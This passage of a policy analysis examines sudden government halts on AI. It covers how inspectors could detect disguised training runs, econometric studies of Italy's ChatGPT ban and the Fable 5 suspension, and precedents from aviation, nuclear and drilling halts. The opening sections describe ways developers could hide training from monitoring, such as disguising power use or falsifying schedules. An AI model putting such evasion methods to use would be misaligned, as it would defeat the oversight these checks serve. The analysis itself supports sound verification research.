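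The simulated power readings show the same effect. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, and the software recognised training in 27% of them under the strongest disguise. Yet 13% of runs lasted a day without being caught, when almost none would have if the results had been independent. The researchers calculated that, for nearly all of these runs, the test would never have raised an alarm, however long it continued. Each run kept roughly the same rhythm all day, so one that was hard to detect in the morning stayed hard to detect.

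Combining different methods therefore helps more than repeating one. If evaluators can check both the power meter and the job schedule, a developer hiding a training job has to disguise its electricity use and also falsify the schedule.

Short halts also leave little time to prepare inspections. Inspectors have to agree on access, install their equipment and record what normal work looks like. If that takes a week, a two-week halt is half over before they can collect much evidence. An authority that expects to order sudden halts would need inspectors and sensors in place beforehand.

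### Could inspectors catch a determined developer?

Optimists can point to the scale of frontier training, which needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and many skilled people. They can also point to the current-sensor tests, in which every disguise whose effect on training speed was measured slowed it down. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that even a fairly simple power meter could make hidden training detectable and expensive.

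More money might also bring quick progress, since few people work on the problem. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes them as a small group of engineers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up the engineers' work. These authors are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but think the tools are worth having in case governments decide to slow it.

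Sceptics reply that training is becoming harder to recognise. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and needs little traffic between chips, so limits on network links might hardly slow it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may eventually become too unreliable to base rules on.

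Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* argues that this makes training less efficient and that governments should still be able to track who is training frontier models. It adds that a shift to reinforcement learning could make tracking harder. If the sites are in different countries, inspectors also need each government's cooperation.

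Some of the disagreement is about what inspectors should try to prove. They could confirm that a data centre runs only inference from permitted models, or they could check that any training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's effort into inference-only verification. It is still the more natural choice for a short emergency halt, because inspectors have fewer distinctions to make when all training is forbidden.

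Any rule with a size threshold leaves smaller runs legal, and better methods let developers achieve more with them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would therefore have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing. Inspecting research ideas would be far more intrusive than counting chips. Covering algorithms and data matters much less for a halt of a few weeks, because new ideas have little time to make up for missing hardware.

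The new sensors aren't ready, as the sceptics say. The published accuracy figures come from simulations or from tests on at most eight chips, and a regulator could not safely rely on them for a cluster of 100,000 chips. But most of this research assumes rival governments that don't trust each other. A government that halts training at a company on its own territory can demand records, question employees and prosecute people who lie to it.

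Legal access to a known cluster's job schedules, together with cloud records and power readings, would probably deter most companies even without perfect detection. Executives facing prison might consider a 30% chance of discovery far too high. An authority that needed near-certainty within days could instead order the cluster to power down completely. An ordinary electricity meter could confirm the shutdown, but customers who relied on those chips would also lose their service.

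## What two sudden bans did to users

Researchers have measured how two sudden halts on deployment affected users: Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best data are about computer programmers, because few other workers leave such detailed public records. Many programmers use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, which records when each action took place and lets anyone see the records of public projects.

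A programmer saves a change to the code as a commit. To add changes to a shared project, they open a pull request, a proposal that someone with permission can merge or reject. A release is a packaged version of the software that other people can download.

### Difference-in-differences

Programmers' output rises and falls for many reasons, so a drop after a ban is not enough to show that the ban caused it. Easter, for example, came nine days after Italy's ban began. Difference-in-differences deals with this problem by subtracting the change in a similar group that did not face the ban:

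effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (France after − France before)

Suppose that Italian programmers average 20 commits in the week before a ban and 17 in the week after it, while French programmers go from 22 to 21. The estimated effect is:

(17 − 20) − (21 − 22) = −2 commits

In a simple before-and-after comparison, all three lost commits would count as an effect of the ban. The main assumption behind the comparison with the French group, known as parallel trends, is that Italian output would have changed by the same amount as French output without the ban. The two groups don't need to start at the same level.

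Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Researchers instead check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the weeks before the ban. They also run placebo tests, which apply the same method to a period with no ban and should find no effect. Neither check rules out a separate event that affected only Italians and began in the same week as the ban.

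Researchers make the comparison for thousands of people at once. Their models adjust for lasting differences between people, such as skill, and for anything that affected everyone on the same date. The result comes with a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. If the interval includes zero, the study has not established that the ban had any effect.

### Three estimates of the Italian ban

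The first estimate of the effects of Italy's ChatGPT ban appeared on 20 April 2023, while the ban was still in force. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, France and Austria. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban began and then recovered.

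The 50% figure covers only the chance that a user published a release on a given day, and only for users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. That chance averaged 2.4%, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.2 points, so the true fall could have been anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths of the average.

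The study's three broader measures of activity did not change significantly for these users, and no measure did for users without a listed organisation. With four measures and two groups, that makes eight tests. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold is about one in three:

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The researchers described releases as their preferred measure, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the dip. But releases are so rare that a two-day dip is weak evidence that programmers' output halved.

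Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain, raised the number of users to 36,358 and compared four working days on each side of the ban. The main measure was now whether a user did any of several kinds of productive work on a given day, such as saving a commit, closing a bug report or publishing a release. The chance of a productive day in Italy rose by 0.6 percentage points from an average of 23%, a change that was not statistically significant.

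The new version also divided users by the age of their accounts. Those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 8% more likely to have a productive day during the ban, but this result is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The evidence that project owners accepted more of these users' code is firmer. Users with older accounts showed no significant change in output, though they may have closed fewer bug reports.

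Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing down less experienced programmers. In 2023 it often wrote faulty code in a confident tone, and a beginner could lose a lot of time looking for the error. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may also just have been a distraction.

The study's overall result depends partly on whether the model allows Italy and the other countries to follow different trends. The main model does, but these trends are hard to estimate from eight days of data. Without them, Italian output rises by a statistically significant 1.2 points. But in a comparison of experienced people working on the same projects, the Italians did less.

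Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They counted the commits, pull requests and new projects of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, then matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. Italian output was 6.4% lower during the ban than expected from the comparison (interval about 2% to 10%), and 8.7% lower in the first week (interval 3% to 14%). It returned to normal after the ban.

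In this study, the newest users' output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no significant change.

| Study | Users | Days or weeks compared | Measure | Result for Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky's first version | About 8,200, in Italy, France and Austria | Two business days on each side | Daily chance of a release | Down about 50%, for users with a listed organisation |
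| Kreitmeir and Raschky's second version | 36,358, in Italy, France, Austria and Spain | Four working days on each side | Daily chance of any productive work | No significant overall change; up about 8% for newer accounts |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022, in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Weekly number of commits, pull requests and new projects | Down 6.4% over the ban and 8.7% in its first week |

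Bonabi and colleagues also looked at effects beyond coding. Italians started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although the evidence is weak. Their reviews and discussions of other people's code did not fall significantly during the ban, but were 9.6% higher than expected after it ended. The researchers think regaining ChatGPT freed up time for this, but Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so its return doesn't explain why they would exceed their old level. Only one of the four weeks after the ban shows a significant rise on its own, so chance is a plausible explanation.

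### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about timing, since four days may be too short to show how a month without ChatGPT affects a software project. But timing can't explain all of it. The longer study found an 8.7% fall in its first week, 1 to 7 April, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall in the four days they analysed after the ban, all of which were in that week.

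The two measures can give different results because a drop from six commits a day to four lowers a count but doesn't change a yes-or-no measure. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions and still found no overall fall. They used logarithms, which limit the influence of the busiest users. The model in the longer study gives those users more weight, so a fall among very active programmers could produce much of the difference between the studies.

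Kreitmeir and Raschky's baseline is just four earlier days, so an unusually quiet few days in Italy would make the following week look better than it was. An eight-week baseline is steadier. The studies also use different comparison countries, although both include France.

The two studies also define experience differently. "Less experienced" means the newer half of accounts in one study, some of them six years old, while "novice" means the newest quarter in the other. This could explain a difference in the size of the estimates, but it doesn't easily explain why one study found a gain and the other a large loss. Account age is also a crude measure of skill, because an experienced programmer can open a new account.

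The longer study also has a weakness. Bonabi and colleagues estimated each week separately and found that output was about 8% lower in the first week of the ban and 7% lower in the fourth, but close to normal in the two weeks between. If losing ChatGPT caused a steady loss, output should have been lower in those weeks too. The fourth week's drop may partly reflect Italy's public holiday on Tuesday 25 April, because the model adjusts for the number of working days but not for Italians who also took the Monday off.

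The longer study is still the better evidence of how much harm a month-long ban does, because it has more users and a better baseline. Most of the evidence is consistent with a fall in total output of between 0% and 10%, but not with the original figure of 50%. It remains unclear whether the ban helped or hurt beginners.

### Getting round the Italian ban

People in Italy could get round OpenAI's block with a virtual private network (VPN). Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control to compare Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries chosen to match its earlier pattern. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on Google's index, and over the week they were about 21 points higher on average. The index measures a topic's popularity relative to its own peak, not its share of all searches.

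Because searching for a VPN doesn't prove that somebody used one, the researchers also looked at Tor, a free network that hides where its users are by routing their traffic through other computers. The number of Italians using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed, but use of its "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9% over the week. All these figures cover the Italian public, not just programmers, and many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers.

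Circumvention biases the estimated effect of a ban towards zero. The researchers count everyone in Italy as having lost ChatGPT, including people who kept using it. If those people were otherwise similar and lost nothing, the relationship is:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share who got round the ban)

If a fifth of programmers got round the ban, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean that the others' output fell by about 10.9%. People who had never used ChatGPT dilute the estimate in the same way, and neither team knew which GitHub users had been using it. Dilution alone cannot turn a loss into a gain, so it does not explain why newer users appeared to do better.

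There is also a bias in the other direction. Setting up a VPN takes time, and in their first paper Kreitmeir and Raschky thought this was probably why releases fell for two days and then recovered. If they were right, some of the output was lost only because users spent time getting round the ban, and that loss would not continue for as long as the ban did.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by analysing the first week separately, reasoning that few people would have found a way round the ban by then. But Italians' searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day, so this helps less than it might seem to.

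Programmers could also switch to other tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, both launched in Europe after the ban. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that no rival chatbot was available, but they overlook Microsoft's Bing. Both teams agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code.

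If many users had switched to Copilot, output should have fallen less in projects using languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in projects using other languages. The difference is consistent with switching, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures.

### Losing Fable 5

Because Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for everyone, users could not get around the June 2026 suspension with a VPN. In that respect the suspension is a cleaner experiment than Italy's ban, but it left no unaffected country to serve as a comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) instead compared Fable users with programmers who had never used it.

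Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request with Fable during the three days before the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

Of the Fable users' pull requests that credited Claude, 82.3% named Fable during those first three days. Fable's share fell to 0.9% during the suspension, when 74.6% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable returned, its share recovered to only 26.9%.

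The incomplete recovery looks like a lasting loss of customers, but part of it comes from the labels. In those two weeks, another 33.7% of the group's pull requests credited Claude without naming a model, and most of these came from one developer who used a custom label. Leaving out all the requests with no model name raises Fable's share to about 41%:

26.9 ÷ (100 − 33.7) ≈ 0.41

That is still half the original share. The first three days were probably unusual because people were trying out a new model. The version that came back also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

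Hua measured productivity by whether a pull request was merged within seven days. In simplified form, the model is:

chance of a merge = developer's usual rate + general level that day + β₀ (before Fable's release) + β₁ (first three days of Fable) + β₃ (after Fable's return)

Each β applies only to Fable users and shows how their merge rate in that period differed from their rate during the suspension, after adjusting for the comparison group. The effect of having Fable is the average of the two periods when it was available:

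(β₁ + β₃) ÷ 2 = 1.4 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so the study found no clear effect. The placebo test compares the weeks before Fable's release with the suspension. Users did not have Fable in either period, so the result should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of Fable, which suggests that the method cannot reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

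Developers did not use Fable for everything when they had it, so the effect on each pull request that did use it should be larger. On average, Fable's share was about 54 points higher in the two periods with access than during the suspension:

(82.3 + 26.9) ÷ 2 − 0.9 = 53.7 points

1.4 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 2.6 points

Hua gives 2.7, presumably from unrounded figures, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The rescaling assumes access to Fable changed the merge rate only for the pull requests that used it. It also assumes the labels are correct, and they probably are in most cases. In a check of other pull requests whose commits named a model, at least 96% of the labels matched.

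### What merge rates leave out

Before Fable's release, the developers who later used it already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged within seven days, so that rate could rise by at most 7.3 points. An increase of 4.3 points, the top of the main interval, would more than halve the share not merged in that time, so the study doesn't rule out a worthwhile improvement.

Merging is also a weak sign of quality in this sample. Hua examined 2,019 of the pull requests and found that authors had merged 95% of them themselves. In 90% of cases, nobody else had approved the change. A merge usually meant that the author was satisfied, and it often came within half an hour of the request being opened.

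Measures with more room to change didn't show a benefit either. The share of pull requests merged within an hour was the same with and without Fable, with a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points either way. Only 0.3% of merged changes were later undone, whichever model had helped write them. The Fable users opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it returned. These daily totals have no reliable comparison group, but they give no sign that work stopped.

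Hua found a significant effect in one of the many alternative analyses. When it included every pull request and weighted developers equally, access to Fable raised the merge rate by 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.1. One positive result among so many could easily occur by chance. Alternatively, Fable may have helped typical developers more than the few very busy ones who dominate the main estimate.

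A separate analysis found a similar result for ordinary model upgrades. Among 1,208 developers who switched to a newer Claude model at one of five releases in 2026, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This interval is much narrower than the one for the suspension, but the developers chose when to switch, and their merge rates were already too high to rise much.

The effect was most likely small because Opus 4.8 was good enough for the work. Fable scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard set of programming problems, against 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Hua argues that developers mostly give AI tools tasks the older model can already do. A stronger model might still have saved them time or solved the occasional very hard problem, but neither would show up in merge rates.

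Fable users also had only three days to get used to the model before the suspension, whereas ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy banned it. A company that had spent a year building products around one model would probably find a sudden halt much more disruptive. An average across 297 programmers can't show whether losing Fable threatened Legion LegalTech's business, as the company claimed in court.

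### Where the users went

The June order stopped almost all use of Fable, but most of the labelled work moved to Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic therefore kept many of the users doing this work, although the figures do not show how much revenue it lost.

It is harder to tell how many people moved to a rival. The share of the group's pull requests that credited Claude at all fell from 16.5% in Fable's first three days to 6.7% during the suspension. Of the 253 developers still opening pull requests, only 84 credited Claude in at least one. The others may have switched to a rival such as OpenAI, written the code themselves, or used Claude without crediting it. However, the share was also 6.7% before Fable's release, so brief enthusiasm for a new model could explain the whole drop.

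Unlabelled work could also bias the merge-rate estimate. If developers sent their hardest tasks to another company's model during the suspension, the tasks left for Opus 4.8 would be easier and losing Fable would look less harmful. To check this, Hua repeated the analysis with every pull request the group had opened, labelled or not. The estimated effect was +0.5 points, with an interval from −2.3 to +3.3. Fable had helped with only 14% of those requests in its first three days and 2% after its return, so this check would probably detect only a very large effect.

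Market-share figures would help but are easy to misread. Some companies route customers' requests to models from many developers and can see which models gain users. Their customers had already set up an easy way to switch, so they probably moved faster than the average Fable user. Open-weight models might also have been gaining share before 12 June, in which case only a rise above that trend could be due to the order.

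### Costs to users and harm prevented

All of these studies estimate losses to users, and only for programmers who work in public. None measures whether the halts prevented any harm. The Garante banned ChatGPT to protect personal data and children, and commit counts don't show whether the ban did so. The US government wanted to keep hacking abilities away from foreign military intelligence services, and Hua's data on ordinary programming don't show whether it succeeded.

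Better data on harm might not settle the question either, because the harms that worried officials are rare. Suppose that a model like Fable would contribute to two serious cyberattacks a year if it stayed available. The expected number in 18 days is about 0.1:

2 × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.1

If such attacks happen independently, there is about a 91% chance of seeing none in 18 days even with the model running, so an attack-free June would be almost no evidence that the suspension worked. Researchers would have to look for more common events, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and estimate how many would have led to an attack.

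Users could easily switch to Opus 4.8, which probably reduced both the harm and the benefit of the June halt. If Opus could do most of what programmers wanted from Fable, it could probably do much of what ordinary hackers wanted too. Anthropic's own tests, in which Opus found the same software flaws, also suggest this. The halt would have been more beneficial if Fable was much better than Opus at the most difficult attacks, as officials believed. Merge rates cannot test that belief, because few of the programmers' everyday tasks were hard enough to show such a difference.

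## Halts on aircraft, reactors and drilling rigs

Governments halted deepwater drilling in 2010, shut down nuclear reactors in 2011 and grounded a model of airliner in 2019. Courts and economists have had years to examine these halts, so the evidence on their legality and cost is better than for any halt on AI.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A second, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. China and Indonesia grounded the MAX the next day, and Britain, Australia and the EU followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, was still insisting the plane was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA grounded the MAX on the afternoon of 13 March, hours after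 Canada, and was the last authority in the world to do so, according to the aviation news service AIN (2019).

US law lets the head of the FAA issue orders that take effect immediately in a safety emergency. The FAA used this power in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), citing new evidence from the wreckage and improved satellite data that together suggested the crashes might have a shared cause. Planes already in the air could land at their next planned stop but could not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly empty planes to storage or repair, and Boeing could make test flights to certify a new design. Officials who halt an AI model could similarly let users finish urgent tasks.

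Compliance was nearly complete, but the fines were probably not the reason. The maximum for a small business was $13,333 a flight, less than a full plane could earn in fares. The FAA could also revoke a pilot's licence or an airline's operating certificate, which would have grounded the airline's other planes too. An airliner also cannot leave unnoticed, because it needs a runway and clearance from air traffic controllers.

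Only three US airlines flew the MAX, and all of them had other planes. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing recommended the grounding that day while saying it still had full confidence in the aircraft. Airlines had 60 days to challenge the grounding in a federal appeals court, but none appears to have done so.

The order had no end date. The FAA would lift it once the emergency no longer required it, a condition so general that Boeing could learn little from it about what it had to fix. The FAA did not propose detailed requirements until August 2020. It approved Boeing's new design on 17 November and lifted the order the next day, 616 days after issuing it.

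Even then, airlines had to complete the required repairs, maintenance and pilot training before a plane could carry passengers, according to a 2020 FAA notice with the same title. The FAA also had to approve each US airline's training programme, and it kept the authority to certify every MAX that Boeing had built since the grounding. Canada and the EU allowed flights again in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

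Boeing kept building the 737 MAX for about ten months after the grounding, because the order banned flights but not manufacture. A halt on AI deployment would be similar if it let the developer continue training.

The grounding was expensive. In January 2020 Boeing put its own costs at more than $18 billion. The safety benefit is harder to estimate, but the MAX had crashed twice in about 22 months of passenger service. At that rate, about two more crashes would have happened during 20 months of normal flying:

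2 × 20 ÷ 22 ≈ 1.8

Two crashes are too few to calculate a precise crash rate. Pilots also knew more about the fault after the first crash. The pandemic cut flying in 2020, although the MAX fleet would otherwise have kept growing. But switching to other aircraft clearly made the halt safer, because most passengers who would have flown on a MAX could take another model with a much better safety record. People who lose access to a dangerous AI model, however, may switch to one that is just as dangerous.

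### Germany's three-month moratorium

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant began on 11 March 2011. Within days, German chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month shutdown of all German reactors that had started operating by 1980. Germany's states supervise its reactors, so state ministries had to issue the orders. On 18 March, Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut both its reactors at Biblis. RWE shut Biblis A immediately, according to World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful*. Biblis B was already closed for maintenance.

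The states relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets them stop a plant temporarily if it may endanger people or property. Öko-Institut (2011), a research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, thought the orders were probably unlawful. It accepted that a suspected danger could justify a shutdown, but only after a full assessment, and the ministries had not made one for any of the seven reactors covered.

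RWE obeyed the order and sued. In February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled the order unlawful because RWE had not had a proper chance to respond. The court also found that the ministry had exceeded its discretion, according to Power Magazine. Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand. *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, from World Nuclear News, reports that the court called the failure to consult RWE "a substantial procedural error".

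German law allows officials to skip a hearing when delay would be dangerous, but Hesse could not convince the judges that this exception applied. The Biblis reactors had been running for more than 30 years, and an earthquake in Japan had not changed their condition.

Becker (2013), in an *Editorial* for a German energy-law journal, pointed out that officials had left out their best argument, which was how poorly the old reactors would withstand a deliberate plane crash. A study completed in 2002 had examined this weakness, using Biblis B as one of its examples, and in 2008 the Federal Administrative Court had accepted that it could justify a suspicion of danger. Becker, a lawyer who had worked on earlier Biblis cases, wondered whether officials had designed the order to fail. He offered no proof, and haste is a simpler explanation.

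RWE claimed €235 million in damages over the moratorium, EnBW €261 million and E.ON €380 million, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. EnBW lost because it had not immediately used every legal means of preventing the damage. In April 2011 it had publicly doubted that the moratorium was lawful but said it would not go to court, as DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reports. A company that stays out of court to win back officials' goodwill may therefore lose its right to compensation.

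Even RWE faced difficulty proving its losses. Becker notes that maintenance on Biblis B was due to last until 18 June 2011, exactly three months after the order. The reactor would probably have earned nothing in that time anyway.

The moratorium had an end date but no conditions for restarting the reactors, and they stayed shut. Biblis lost its right to generate power on 6 August 2011, when a new law took effect, according to the Hessischer Landtag's *Rückbau des Atomkraftwerkes Biblis*. Germany lost eight reactors with a combined capacity of 8,336 MW, including one that had long been closed.

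Electricity traders correctly expected several German reactors to stay closed after the three-month halt, according to a 2014 article by the economist Stefan Thoenes in *The Energy Journal*. Thoenes modelled how German electricity prices normally follow the prices of natural gas and carbon-emission permits, then examined contracts for future delivery. He concluded that traders had quickly allowed for the lost capacity. Prices after the announcement therefore reflected the expected cost of permanent closures as well as that of the three-month halt. Customers of a halted AI model would also respond to how long they expected the halt to last, whatever its official end date.

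### Japan's reactors and deaths from cold

Japan closed its reactors gradually, without a national order to close them all. In May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked the operator of the Hamaoka plant to shut it. He had no legal power to insist, but the company complied within days. Other reactors closed for routine inspections and did not get permission to restart on schedule. Of Japan's 54 reactors, 37 were running when the Fukushima accident began, and none were running by May 2012. Two reactors at the Ohi plant restarted that July and ran until September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015.

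After the nuclear halt, power companies replaced the lost electricity mainly by burning more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) uses monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014 to examine whether people then heated their homes less and died from the cold.

Each region had one electricity company, which needed the government's permission to change its prices. Prices mostly rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. The study used these differences in the size and timing of price rises much as a difference-in-differences study uses a group that a halt did not affect. It also adjusted for weather, household characteristics,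 seasonal patterns in each city and nationwide changes.

The estimated price elasticity was −0.303, so a 10% price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3%. Use fell about two months after prices changed, probably because people learned the new price from their bills. The response was clearer in winter than in summer.

The researchers then examined how the price of electricity changed the effect of cold weather on deaths. Each hour below 0°C raised mortality, and it raised mortality more when electricity was expensive. They attributed about 320 of the 1,683 cold-related deaths a year in these cities to higher prices, or 1,280 deaths over four years. The cities held 28% of Japan's population, so a simple national estimate is:

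1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600

This assumes that the rest of Japan had similar weather and reacted to prices in the same way. But even among the regions studied, Hokkaido, in the far north, averaged 2,011 hours below freezing a year, while the Tokyo region averaged 43. The main result held when the researchers left out the two northernmost regions, where more people heat their homes with kerosene or gas, but the national total is still imprecise.

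Electricity prices also rose for reasons other than the shutdown. World oil prices were high in these years, and electricity became 14% more expensive in Okinawa, which had no reactors. If Tokyo's prices would have risen by the same amount anyway, the shutdown caused only 24 of the 38 percentage points by which they rose. The halt could therefore have caused well under 1,280 deaths, unless deaths from the extra fuel's pollution, which the study did not count, made up the difference.

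Neidell and colleagues compare their national figure with estimates of 130 eventual deaths from the accident's radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. In the abstract of the study's first version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), they concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. They dropped that conclusion from the revised abstract but kept the comparison in the text.

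The relevant comparison for Japan's decision to close its other reactors is with the deaths that future accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running, which nobody can observe. The earlier accident's death toll is a poor test of the decision because the closures could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened.

The study is still a useful warning about indirect harm. An assessment of the shutdown that covered only power companies would have missed all of these deaths. Similarly, a study of an AI halt that covered only the developer's customers could miss harm to other people, such as the patients of a hospital that had lost a diagnostic tool.

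### The deepwater drilling moratorium

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and starting the largest oil spill in US history. On 28 May the Interior Department suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work at 33 wells. *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster* (Schiff, 2010) explains that the department relied on its power to suspend offshore activity that creates an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm.

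Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, and other companies sued. On 22 June Martin Feldman, a federal judge in Louisiana, issued a preliminary injunction against the moratorium. He thought the companies would probably succeed in showing that the department had acted arbitrarily. Nothing suggested that Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had considered alternatives, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). The court also gave the government 21 days to report in detail on how it had complied (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010).

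In *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010), the Center for Progressive Reform objected that the judge had ignored the emergency and paid too little attention to Congress's wish that officials suspend dangerous drilling. David Guest, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice, compared the moratorium to grounding a fleet of airliners after a crash, in *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*. The comparison helps his case less than it seems to, because the FAA had evidence of a similar failure in two nearly identical planes before it grounded the MAX. The Interior Department stopped deepwater drilling by every company after one blowout, whatever the company's equipment or safety record.

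*The Economic Impact of an Offshore Drilling Ban* (Kreutzer and Ligon, 2010), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted on 1 July that drilling had not resumed after the injunction. Companies had little reason to begin drilling an expensive well when a higher court might stop the work. The appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, but on 12 July Salazar issued a new one, which was explained more fully and defined by drilling equipment instead of water depth.

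Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, about seven weeks early, after the department had written new safety rules. Companies had to show that they met the rules and could contain a blowout. Officials approved the first new deepwater well of the suspended kind in late February 2011, more than four months later. Feldman held the department in contempt for getting around his injunction, but the appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the injunction had not forbidden a new moratorium.

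The Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) predicted that the drilling halt would cost the Gulf region billions of dollars in lost economic activity. The institute campaigns against restrictions on fossil fuels, but the government also expected the halt to put thousands of people out of work, at least temporarily.

*The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (Aldy, 2014) compared employment and wages in affected coastal areas with those elsewhere in the region, before and after the spill. Louisiana's coastal parishes (the state's counties) had a net gain in both, including the parishes most dependent on oil. Florida's Gulf Coast counties lost jobs, especially south of the Panhandle, where the economy depends more on tourism than on drilling. Data on sales taxes, hotel employment, the number of businesses and air arrivals were consistent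 with these results.

Aldy's results are strong evidence against the predictions of large net job losses in Louisiana, but they do not show that the moratorium was harmless. The moratorium overlapped with the spill and the clean-up, on which BP, the company responsible for the well, was spending billions of dollars. Clean-up work could have replaced many of the jobs lost on rigs and supply ships. Drilling companies also had reason to keep skilled crews through a halt they expected to last only months.

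The effects of an AI halt might be just as hard to isolate. If a government halted a model after a major cyberattack, companies would be repairing their systems and hiring security staff in the same weeks that programmers lost access to the model.

### Haste and the courts

Courts ruled against all of these orders except the fastest. The FAA acted three days after the second MAX crash, and no court overturned its order. Hesse acted a week after the Fukushima accident began, and it lost in court. The Interior Department took 38 days to impose its moratorium, but a judge blocked it 25 days later.

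The FAA had specific evidence about the planes it was grounding and a statute written for immediate orders. Hesse had not given RWE a hearing, and the Interior Department had not justified stopping so many rigs. Either could probably have corrected its mistake with a few more days' work. A government that wants to halt an AI model could give the developer at least a few hours to respond to the evidence, and record why a narrower order would not be enough.

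US officials spoke to Anthropic before the June letter, but the company says they gave it almost no details to respond to. That might matter less in an American court than it did in Germany, because export-control orders are exempt from the ordinary review that Hornbeck used against the drilling moratorium.

Neither halt ended when the government lost in court. By the time RWE won, Parliament had closed Biblis permanently, and the rigs stayed idle between Salazar's two orders. If a developer sues after a sudden halt, a ruling will therefore probably help it more with compensation than with getting its model back quickly, and in the United States it may not get compensation either.

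### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Feature | Boeing 737 MAX | German reactors | Deepwater rigs | Hosted AI model | AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Controllers track every flight | The grid shows whether a plant is producing power | Rigs are easy to see at sea | Any customer can test access | Looks much like serving customers |
| Licence needed first | For the design, each plane and the airline | For each plant | For each well | None in the US | None in the US |
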